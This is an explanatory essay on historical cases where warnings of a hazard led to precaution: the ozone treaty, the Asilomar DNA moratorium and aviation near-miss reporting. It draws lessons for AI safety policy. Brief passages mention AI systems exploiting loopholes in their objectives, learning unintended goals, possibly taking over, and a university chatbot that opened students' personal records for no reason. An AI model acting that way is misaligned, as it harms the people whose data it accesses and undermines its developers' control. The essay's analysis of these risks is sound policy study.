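# Cases where advance warning of a technological hazard produced timely precaution

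## The three cases and why they are cited in the debate over AI

People debating artificial intelligence often ask whether companies and governments will use the time to make AI safe if it grows more powerful gradually and gives visible warnings. Those who try to answer often look at how societies handled earlier hazards, and they regularly cite three successes. The first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The second is the decision by biologists in 1974 and 1975 to hold off from some experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. The third is commercial aviation, which was once dangerous but became very safe as airlines and regulators learned from what went wrong.

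Each case is a candidate for timely precaution, meaning action that reduces a hazard before it has done most of the harm it could do. Some harm may come first. Air crashes had killed thousands of people before the industry began to collect reports of narrow escapes, and the ozone layer was already thinning when governments signed the treaty.

Much of the worry about AI concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, describes several ways alignment can fail even when everybody means well. For example, a system may find a loophole in the objective its developers wrote down, or learn a goal in training that nobody chose. The chapter also ranks risks by severity. Humanity could eventually recover from a catastrophe that affected a tenth of the world's population,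 but it could not learn from one that ended or permanently disempowered it. Any learning therefore has to happen earlier, from weaker systems and smaller accidents.

This is why the speed of AI progress matters so much to the argument. In a gradual takeoff, AI rises far above human ability over years, with visible intermediate stages. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave two reasons to welcome one: people can correct AI systems while they are in use, and the systems will probably fail in survivable ways before they fail in ways that could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, had described a much faster takeoff, recounted in Barnett (2023), *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. In it, a small team makes a discovery in obscurity, and its AI surpasses everyone within weeks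 or hours. Governments would then have no time to respond, so their record on CFCs would hardly be relevant.

Extra time is also of little use unless developers know what to do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. (Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability.) Amodei now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But he reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Even a gradual takeoff may therefore leave few years to prepare.

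### What happened in each case

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable industrial gases that manufacturers once put into spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone means more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and eye damage. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries restricted the gases on their own, while Japan, Britain, France and other producers resisted, according to Jehn's June 2026 history of the treaty that eventually followed. Talks sped up after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The treaty controls CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances.

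The scientists doing recombinant DNA research raised the alarm about it themselves. They had learned to insert genes from one organism into another, often into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of them wondered whether the products could escape and cause disease. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to join a moratorium (an agreed halt, for a time or until a condition is met) on certain experiments. After a meeting at Asilomar in California, most of the work resumed under containment, which uses physical barriers or weakened organisms to keep an experiment's products from spreading.

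No single early warning led to precaution in aviation. For decades, investigators had looked for hazards by studying crashes, so they found them only after an accident. In late 1974 a United Airlines crew made a mistake on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and barely cleared the ground. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made much the same mistake on the same approach and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The US government soon set up a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers could report near misses like United's, events that could have caused an accident but did not.

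| Year | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | | Biologists at a research conference ask for a study of the risks | |
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning | Berg's group calls for a moratorium on some experiments | The TWA airliner crashes near Dulles |
| 1975 | | The Asilomar meeting agrees on containment | |
| 1976 | | The US National Institutes of Health issue guidelines for the research | NASA begins to run the reporting system |
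| 1985 | Governments agree in Vienna to cooperate on research and monitoring, without cuts; scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | | |
| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | | |

The biologists' first concerns led to official guidelines in three years. Near-miss reporting began less than two years after the crash that prompted it. The ozone treaty took thirteen years, a long time by the standards of AI, although some countries had limited CFC sprays well before then.

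### How writers on AI use the cases

Some people cite cases like these to predict what will happen. The clearest example is Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal 2019) reported that Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, put the chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention at 90%. Shah expected development to be gradual and researchers to correct safety problems as they appeared. A newsletter issue, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, summarizes this view in Shah's own words, "we will see problems in advance, and we will solve them". Shah's reason was that nobody wants to build unaligned AI.

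In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, one of three observations that make Shah a little more optimistic is that planes don't crash. Shah had already said in the newsletter that the likely point of disagreement is whether AI researchers will really solve the problems they see or only patch over them until the next, stronger system. The history of aviation is relevant to that question because it is evidence about how people behave, but whether weaker AI systems will show the dangers of stronger ones is a question about AI. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah still expected to see problems coming, with some risk remaining when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over.

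Barnett makes a similar forecast but draws on the regulation of technology in general and names none of the three cases. Governments have regulated many earlier technologies as they spread, and Barnett expects them to do the same with AI, more strictly as it grows more capable. The evidence is mostly from 2023: open letters from scientists, a summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI, all at a time when AI had done little harm. From this Barnett concluded that stories in which humanity fails to respond to the danger were probably wrong, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

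Others make the more modest claim that success is possible. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, call the ozone layer the first and only planetary system that humans have endangered and then brought back towards health. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Susan Solomon*, that a generation raised on environmental frustration ought to know about it. Solomon was also the guest on Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode that looks to the Montreal Protocol for lessons about uncontrollable AI. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, make the same kind of argument using nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples. A single success is enough to show that people can cooperate against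 a global hazard, though showing that they usually will takes much more evidence.

Sceptics answer that Montreal was an easy case. On the treaty's anniversary in September 2024, Tom Dlal praised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. Another user replied that it was "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because there were few production plants, a concentrated industry and simple substitutes, and that it was a poor guide to harder problems such as AI. The exchange is brief and nobody in it offers data, but it also includes the main counter-argument, that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so the two problems may be alike in that respect. Jehn also calls the ozone problem relatively straightforward, but is comparing it with climate change.

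*When have warning shots led to international...* develops this doubt more systematically by comparing ozone with nuclear accidents and pandemics. It defines a warning shot as an event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to politicians and the public. Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within about five months, while the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania seven years earlier led to none. The essay attributes the difference to whether certain conditions were already in place, including a trusted international body, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders and a ready solution. Ozone had nearly all of them by 1985. With AI, according to the essay, causes will be harder to trace, rivalry between states is strong, and no international body has both the expertise and the standing to bring governments together. Because these conditions come from a few well-known cases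 and, by the essay's own account, are hard to separate cleanly, they are better used as a checklist than treated as a law.

Choosing three successes leaves out the warnings that people handled badly. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to the COVID pandemic. Experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks, and most people agree that governments handled the pandemic poorly. On this view, even a large and nearly unambiguous warning about AI might bring a weak response, or one that backfires. This pessimism has a long history in the field. *Elites and AI*, an early collection of opinions on whether the world's elites would manage the creation of AI well, opens with its compiler's answer, "probably not".

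*The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explicitly examines one of the three cases for its relevance to the AI debate. Grace examined whether scientists had really foreseen a danger and prevented it, and concluded that the dangers they feared were fairly immediate and turned out to be effectively nonexistent. The moratorium is therefore an odd example of timely precaution, since there was little hazard to reduce, but it can still show how researchers behave when they believe there is one.

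*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that history has many precedents for very large efforts once the will is there. The obstacles Carlsmith sees are specific to AI. For example, algorithmic progress is much harder to monitor than the large stocks of chips that frontier developers now depend on.

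### Six explanations

People who agree that the three cases were successes still disagree about why. The reason matters for AI because AI may share only some of the conditions that led to success. The explanations below can all be true, and none has to fit all three cases.

- Clear causal evidence. Scientists could say which chemicals destroyed ozone, how they did it and whom the loss would hurt, and governments found that hard to refuse.
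- Low cost. Precaution was cheap next to the damage it prevented. The strongest form of this explanation concerns a country's unilateral payoff, which is what it gains, after costs, if it takes the precaution and no other country does. A country with a positive payoff has reason to act even without a treaty.
- Few producers with substitutes. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could turn to selling substitutes, meaning products or processes that give users most of the same benefit without the hazard.
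- An adjustable treaty. Governments could start with modest cuts and tighten them later. An adjustment changes the control schedule of a chemical already listed in the Montreal Protocol and binds all parties without new ratification. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a chemical, and binds only the states that ratify it.
- Scientists' self-restraint. The biologists who understood recombinant DNA best raised the alarm about their own work and stopped some of it before any law told them to.
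- Learning from failures. Airlines and regulators did not have to foresee every hazard. They made a routine of finding out why planes crashed, and later why they nearly crashed, and of passing the lesson on. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, gives an example of an organisation without that routine. August, an AI auditor, found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records for no reason. The engineers had fixed the fault and kept no official record of it.

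## The view that clear evidence of cause and harm compelled action on ozone

The simplest explanation of the Montreal Protocol is that scientists found out what CFCs were doing to the ozone layer and governments acted on it. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives the familiar version, in which the discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 frightened the public and governments agreed to cuts two years later. Scientists did understand the cause unusually well, but they were much less sure how much harm to expect, and governments made some of the most important decisions before anyone had confirmed ozone loss.

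### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃). Nearly 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 km up. Only about three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere are ozone.

The qualities that made CFCs useful also made them dangerous. They hardly react with anything and barely dissolve in water, so neither chemistry nor rain removes them from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight does not break them up there either, because they are transparent to the wavelengths that reach that far down. Molina and Rowland calculated in 1974 that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years, which is long enough for them to drift into the stratosphere. At 20 to 40 km they meet ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths, and it splits off a chlorine atom:

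CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from ozone and gives it up again to a single oxygen atom, of which the stratosphere has a small supply:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat the cycle, which makes it a catalyst. The cycle stops when chlorine enters a more stable compound, for example by taking a hydrogen atom from methane to form hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can later release it. Albritton, in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, wrote that each chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, while IISD gives more than 100,000. At either rate, a gas present in parts per billion can thin an ozone layer thousands of times more abundant.

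### A prediction made before any loss

Molina and Rowland had not observed any damage when they published their paper in *Nature* in June 1974. They had measured how two CFCs absorb ultraviolet light in the laboratory and combined the results with production figures and a simple model of how gases mix upwards. Factories were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two gases a year, and output was growing. Even at constant output, the amount in the atmosphere would eventually rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Chlorine atoms would then be released at roughly the same rate as other researchers expected high-flying aircraft to release nitric oxide molecules. Those researchers thought the nitric oxide would thin the ozone layer by 6%. Molina and Rowland offered this as a comparison and asked for better estimates "in the immediate future".

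A year earlier, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone for decades, but they were thinking of rocket exhaust, and nobody knew of a large source. Molina and Rowland identified one in the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators.

Their paper also contained the main argument for acting early. Because CFCs take so long to rise, any ozone loss that scientists detected would keep growing for some time, and recovery could take as long as the gases last. Waiting for a measured loss would therefore make a larger one unavoidable.

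The two chemists pointed out that the calculations covered only reactions between gases. They left out chlorine reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere because scientists knew almost nothing about them. Those reactions turned out to be a major cause of ozone loss over Antarctica.

### Estimates that would not settle

The US government asked the National Academy of Sciences how much ozone the world might lose. In 1976 the Academy's research council estimated an eventual loss of 7.5% if people kept releasing the gases. In 1979 it raised the estimate to 16.5%, with half of the loss coming within 30 years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported the increase alongside a British government study, which concluded that nobody yet understood the subject well enough for such estimates to mean much.

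The British doubts soon looked reasonable. By 1981 the best calculations gave an ozone loss of perhaps 6%, according to Cicerone's *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, a paper commissioned for the Academy's next review. Science News, in *Ozone Depletion* (1982), reported in a headline that scientists had halved their estimates.

The estimates changed because chemists kept remeasuring the speed of reactions that affect the chlorine cycle indirectly. Several new results lowered the amount of hydroxyl calculated for the lower stratosphere. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so less hydroxyl meant less active chlorine and more surviving ozone. Cicerone expected the estimates to keep rising and falling.

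The underlying theory was much more stable. Cicerone reported that stratospheric measurements had supported every element of it, and that no serious doubt remained that chlorine attacked ozone at around 40 km. Below 30 km the chemistry was more complicated, and extra ozone might form there and offset much of the loss higher up. Scientists could therefore be confident that CFCs destroyed ozone without knowing whether people on the ground would lose much of their protection from ultraviolet light.

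American policy did not track the estimates of ozone loss. Rabin's *Ozone Depletion Revisited* reports that the Academy published its first findings in 1976 and 1977, Congress soon directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer, and the ban on CFC sprays came in 1978. The estimated loss then more than doubled, yet the United States imposed no further limits before the Protocol. The law that directed the EPA to regulate also required federal agencies to report to Congress every two years on the state of the research. According to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the EPA asked for another review because of this requirement.

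### The hole over Antarctica

British scientists had measured ozone from the ground in Antarctica since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, they found that ozone at two stations, Halley and Faraday, had been falling each spring when the sun came back since the mid-1970s. They published the result in May 1985. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues put the spring loss at Halley at about 30% in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators at Montreal, gave a figure of about 40% compared with the 1960s in testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Either loss had already happened and was far larger than the few per cent that forecasters had been arguing about.

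Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, used the Antarctic ozone losses to criticise the models. Recent calculations had suggested that ozone would change little for at least another decade, but these were for 30° north, and people had assumed they applied to the whole planet. The three scientists suspected that chlorine caused the losses, and thought that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to it.

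They had identified the right cause, though it took more than two years to confirm. Bowman (1986) argued from satellite data that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere had contributed to the decline, and other researchers studied the effects of solar activity. In the explanation that was confirmed, winds isolate the air over Antarctica during the dark polar winter, and it becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the surfaces of the cloud particles release chlorine from the stable compounds that normally keep it from destroying ozone. When sunlight returns in spring, the active chlorine destroys ozone quickly until warmer air arrives.

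The ozone loss was also abrupt. As Benedick told the Senate, chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone before the springtime collapse began. Even careful monitoring of ozone alone would have given no warning during that rise.

In August and September 1987 scientists sent balloons and two aircraft, a DC-8 fitted out as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane, into the stratosphere over Antarctica to investigate the ozone loss. They measured gases present in parts per trillion. About two weeks after governments signed the Protocol, the scientists announced preliminary results, which showed a great deal of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. The teams presented their full analysis in Colorado the following May. According to *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, an article in *Physics Today*, the analysis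 left no doubt that CFCs were mainly responsible.

Meanwhile, the Ozone Trends Panel had been checking whether the rest of the world was losing ozone too. The panel, more than 100 scientists brought together by NASA and other agencies in October 1986, reanalysed nearly all the measurements from the ground and from satellites. In March 1988 it reported that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7–3.0% since 1969, after allowing for natural cycles. The winter fall was 2.3–6.2%, larger than the 0.8–2.0% that most models had predicted.

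The panel was more careful than Benedick, who recalled that it put the blame on CFCs "beyond dispute". Its members wrote that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic loss, but that the northern loss "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other trace gases. They also rejected an earlier claim, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone every year. Part of the instruments had degraded in orbit, and researchers had corrected for it wrongly.

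### Which came first

| Date | Science | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland predict a loss | |
| 1976 | The Academy estimates an eventual loss of 7.5% | |
| 1978 | | The United States bans most CFC sprays |
| 1979 | The Academy raises its estimate to 16.5% | |
| 1981 | Calculations give a loss of about 6% | |
| March 1985 | | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, without cuts |
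| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the Antarctic loss | |
| Late 1986 | | Negotiations on the Protocol begin |
| September 1987 | Aircraft are sampling the hole | Governments sign the Protocol |
| October 1987 | First results point to chlorine | |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses in the north | The United States ratifies the Protocol |
| September 1988 | | The head of the EPA calls for a complete phase-out |
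| 1990 | | Governments agree to phase CFCs out |

The discovery of the ozone hole cannot have prompted the Vienna Convention, which governments signed about two months before the discovery was published. It also cannot have prompted the earlier American spray ban, which IISD mistakenly lists among the measures countries took after the discovery. That mistake makes the discovery look more decisive than it was.

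The discovery of the ozone hole could still have influenced the Protocol. Governments that had accepted no cuts in Vienna promised thirty months later to halve their use of CFCs, and the discovery was the most dramatic event in between. Newspapers around the world covered it, and people worried about skin cancer and blindness. Every delegate in Montreal would have known about the hole whether or not it was on the agenda. The theory that best explained it was also the one on which scientists had based their warnings for a decade.

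The people closest to the talks described the evidence as less clear. Albritton, an atmospheric scientist at a US government laboratory, said soon after Montreal that experts had not offered negotiators the ozone hole or the new studies of global trends as reasons for the treaty, because scientists did not yet agree about either. Benedick recalled that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.

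The negotiators relied on forecasts instead. Albritton listed the ones they saw, which assumed that carbon dioxide and methane would keep rising and offset some of the damage:

- If CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone within 75 years.
- If emissions stayed at current levels, the average loss would be no more than about 2%.
- Even with that freeze, the loss would reach 4% at 40° north and as much as 7% at 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, Helsinki and Leningrad.

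Albritton thought the last of these was probably the most telling, because losses of that size went well beyond natural variation. It meant a freeze would not be enough. The forecast of 10% had done much to bring the governments together in the first place. CFC production had levelled off after 1974, helped by the American spray ban, and for a while the problem seemed to be solving itself. Then production began rising again by several per cent a year. By 1987 the outlook for emissions looked worse than it had in 1979, though the damage expected from steady emissions was smaller than the Academy's 1979 estimate. The two damage estimates are not strictly comparable.

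Albritton and Benedick are reliable sources on what experts told the delegates, but less reliable on what the delegates thought. Benedick also had some reason to stress the scientific uncertainty, since it makes the diplomacy more impressive. But their accounts agree with each other and with the dates. The 1987 cuts were officially based on models, and the research flights that would establish the cause of the ozone hole were still under way when governments signed.

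Leaving out the disputed measurements was sensible at the time. CFCs did turn out to have caused the hole, but the alarming satellite trend came largely from a faulty correction, and a treaty that depended on it would have been easy to attack a few months later. The models also had serious faults. They had missed the hole entirely and underestimated the winter losses in the north. Both errors happened to make the danger look smaller than it was, so correcting them strengthened the case for cuts.

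The evidence is much more likely to have driven what happened next. In November 1987, after a conference had confirmed the expedition's findings, members of the US Congress called for talks on a stronger treaty, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. The Trends Panel reported in March 1988, and that same month DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, dropped its refusal to stop producing them. In September the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, called for a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described this as a major change of policy and the first time Thomas had said that countries must go beyond the Protocol. Less than two years later, governments agreed to phase out CFCs. Benedick said that before these findings, none of the negotiators at Montreal could have dreamed of moving so fast.

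In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) goes further and calls it a myth that settled science had much to do with the original agreement. Grundmann points to the American controls of the 1970s, which Congress authorised without any evidence of thinner ozone, stronger ultraviolet light or actual harm. Grundmann gives more weight to politics, including the arrival of the Greens in the German parliament, after which the European Community stopped resisting a treaty. The paper is a short polemic against a claim that cost-benefit analysis had decided the matter, and much of its history comes from Benedick's own book, so it is not an independent check on Benedick's account. Grundmann is right that the science was not settled by September 1987, but says little about the theory, which had survived thirteen years of testing and provided the only reason to restrict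 a gas that was harmless to breathe.

A shared body of evidence also helped governments negotiate. In the mid-1980s, some 150 scientists from several countries wrote a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which Albritton called the real foundation of what experts presented at Montreal. It gave delegates from rival countries the same facts to start from, which Benedick considered essential to any agreement. The United States still pressed for deep cuts while Britain opposed them, citing scientific uncertainty. Both governments had access to the same forecasts, so the evidence alone cannot explain their disagreement.

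## The view that states act when precaution pays for itself

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains the disagreement between the United States and Britain by what each country expected to gain and lose at home. Sunstein draws heavily on the economist Scott Barrett, who studies why some environmental treaties work and others fail. Both conclude that the ozone treaty was an exceptionally good bargain for the United States, which would have gained even if it had made the cuts alone.

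### What the United States expected to gain

The official estimates came from the EPA. Sunstein takes them from a book by Barrett and gives them in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All parties carry out the Protocol | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar spent, and the treaty about $170. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone sixtyfold, they would still have exceeded the country's costs.

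The benefits came from protecting people's health. The EPA projected that without controls ozone loss would cause more than 5 million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce these to about 200,000 deaths and 2 million cases.

Economists comparing those harms with the cost of replacing CFCs had to put a value on a life and choose a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it comes. A dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about 37 cents today at a rate of 1% a year, but less than one cent at 5%. Many of the projected deaths were generations away, so a high rate would have removed much of the benefit. Officials chose a fairly low one. Stephen DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) describes this as an ethical choice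 to treat generations equally, after which any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

Sunstein also gives rough global figures for 1987 to 2060, based on a Canadian study. Avoiding 333,500 deaths from skin cancer accounts for $333 billion of the benefits, or about $1 million per death. Including other avoided illnesses and avoided damage to crops, fisheries and materials, the benefits total about $1.1 trillion, against costs of $235 billion.

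Official estimates of the lives at stake varied widely. Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers used a much lower one in a memo four months before the treaty. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) wrote that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. Most of the benefit therefore came from the early steps rather than the deeper cuts that divided the negotiators. Even so, at $1 million each and before discounting, the extra 78,700 lives would have been worth more than the whole $21 billion.

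*EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, disputes the EPA's later benefit estimates of $8 trillion to $32 trillion. The institute objects that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light or clearly linked ozone loss to the increase in skin cancer. Measurements taken after the controls began cannot show how much harm the controls prevented, but the institute is right that the estimates rest on long chains of assumptions. The case for acting did not require such large totals, because the benefits would still have been many times the cost if ozone loss would have killed one million Americans instead of five million.

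Other countries' emissions made a treaty worth having as well. The EPA's projections of ozone loss were:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| All parties carry out the Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have delayed the damage, but growing emissions elsewhere would have cancelled almost all of their effect by the end of the century. On the EPA's figures, cooperation from other countries was worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States.

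### When a country gains by acting alone

Let *c* be the cost to a country of making cuts, *b* the benefit it gets from its own cuts, and *B* the benefit it gets if every country makes them. A country's net gain from acting alone is *b* − *c*, so it benefits if *b* > *c*. If *b* < *c* < *B* for every country, each loses by acting alone but all would gain by acting together.

Suppose there are three identical countries, and a cut by any one of them is worth 6 to each of the three, so *b* = 6 and *B* = 18. All three benefit because the ozone layer is what the OECD calls a classic public good, meaning nobody can be shut out of its benefits. The table shows what one country ends up with at three different costs.

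| | *c* = 4 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cuts and the others do not | 2 | −4 | −14 |
| All three cut | 14 | 8 | −2 |
| The others cut and it does not | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Nobody cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If cutting costs 4, a country does better by cutting, whether or not the others do. It gets 2 instead of 0 if they don't cut, and 14 instead of 12 if they do.

At a cost of 10, all three would prefer joint action, worth 8 each, to no action. But each does better by staying out, whatever the others do, so nobody cuts and everyone gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Barrett (1999) describes as a game in which players who each pursue their own interests leave the group with an unsatisfying result. Countries competing to build advanced AI may face one if they would lose too much by holding back alone. A treaty can solve the problem only if it removes the temptation to stay out.

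At a cost of 20, the countries lose even if they all take part, and they have no reason to want the treaty.

On the EPA's figures, the United States was in the first of these positions on ozone, with a *b* of 1,373 and a *c* of only 21. Its behaviour was consistent with this. Americans had more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays before the spray ban of 1978. In 1983 the government began asking other countries to adopt the same ban, which would have protected Americans at almost no further cost to them. Sunstein also cites the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who found that many countries cut their CFC emissions before the Protocol took effect and by more than it required. But he concedes that the prospect of a treaty may have prompted some of those cuts.

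The argument explains Britain less well. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, its government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries, and a spray ban would have cost it more than it cost the United States. But Britain would also have benefited from preventing skin cancer, and Sunstein does not estimate how much it stood to gain. He suggests that European governments may have misjudged their own interests. That is plausible, but it means that governments may not act even when precaution would pay for itself.

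### The comparison with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Sunstein compares it with the Montreal Protocol using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. By their estimates, compliance would have cost the United States $325 billion in 1990 dollars. It would have brought the country benefits of $12 billion if every party complied, and roughly nothing if the country acted alone. The United States was therefore in the third position in the example, in which a country loses even when everyone takes part.

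The benefits were small because the treaty would have done little about warming. It put no limits on China or India and set limits for the others only slightly below their 1990 emissions. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that it would lower temperatures in 2100 by 0.03°C. The cost ranged from $91 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide to $852 billion if they could not trade them at all. Even the lowest figure was several times the expected benefit.

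American politicians reacted to the two treaties as one would expect from these figures. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously under Ronald Reagan, who had little enthusiasm for environmental rules. In 1997, under Bill Clinton, it voted 95–0 to ask him not to accept a climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or set no limits for developing countries. Britain, which had resisted cuts in CFCs, supported Kyoto. By then its emissions were 5% below their 1990 level, so its promise was easier to keep than it looked.

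The figures for Kyoto are much more open to dispute than those for Montreal. Sunstein puts the worldwide benefits at $96 billion and the worldwide costs at $217 billion or more. But Barrett (1998) concluded in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that total benefits should exceed total costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible.

Two treaties are also very few to generalise from. Sunstein points out that, on these figures, Montreal was good for both the United States and the world and Kyoto was bad for both, so a government that cared about the whole world equally would have made the same two choices. He replies that officials in Washington counted only American costs and benefits when they analysed the ozone treaty. This is reasonable evidence about their motives, though the low discount rate suggests that they also cared about Americans not yet born.

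### How the treaty changed the payoffs for reluctant states

Many countries did not share the American position. Developing countries used few CFCs but wanted more refrigerators, and skin cancer is a smaller danger to people with dark skin. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. If the treaty had left developing countries out, manufacturers could have moved there and kept making CFCs.

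Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must persuade countries to join, make them comply and still require large cuts. Negotiators can easily achieve any one of these if they give up another. Barrett (2009) reports in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that Kyoto had no effective penalty and that Canada's emissions in 2006 were 28% above the limit it had accepted. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, changed what countries could gain by joining and by staying out.

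Trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay out of the treaty, which bans trade between parties and non-parties in ozone-depleting substances and products that contain them. Negotiators also considered banning trade in goods made with these substances but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but dropped the idea when experts judged it unworkable. Barrett thinks the threat to restrict trade was believable because the parties would have wanted to carry it out to keep their own industries from losing business to countries outside the treaty. They never had to, which fits his explanation but also makes it hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

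A grace period made joining cheaper for some developing countries. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person could delay compliance for ten years, according to a Clinton White House summary. They could increase their use up to a limit during that time, and then had another ten years to halve it.

In 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, meaning the extra expense of complying with the Montreal Protocol. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), published by the Stimson Center, a think tank, reports that contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. It credits the money with helping to attract China and calls the funding critical to getting more states to sign. The EPA had valued other countries' cooperation at $2.2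 trillion to the United States alone, far more than the fund has cost, even allowing for inflation.

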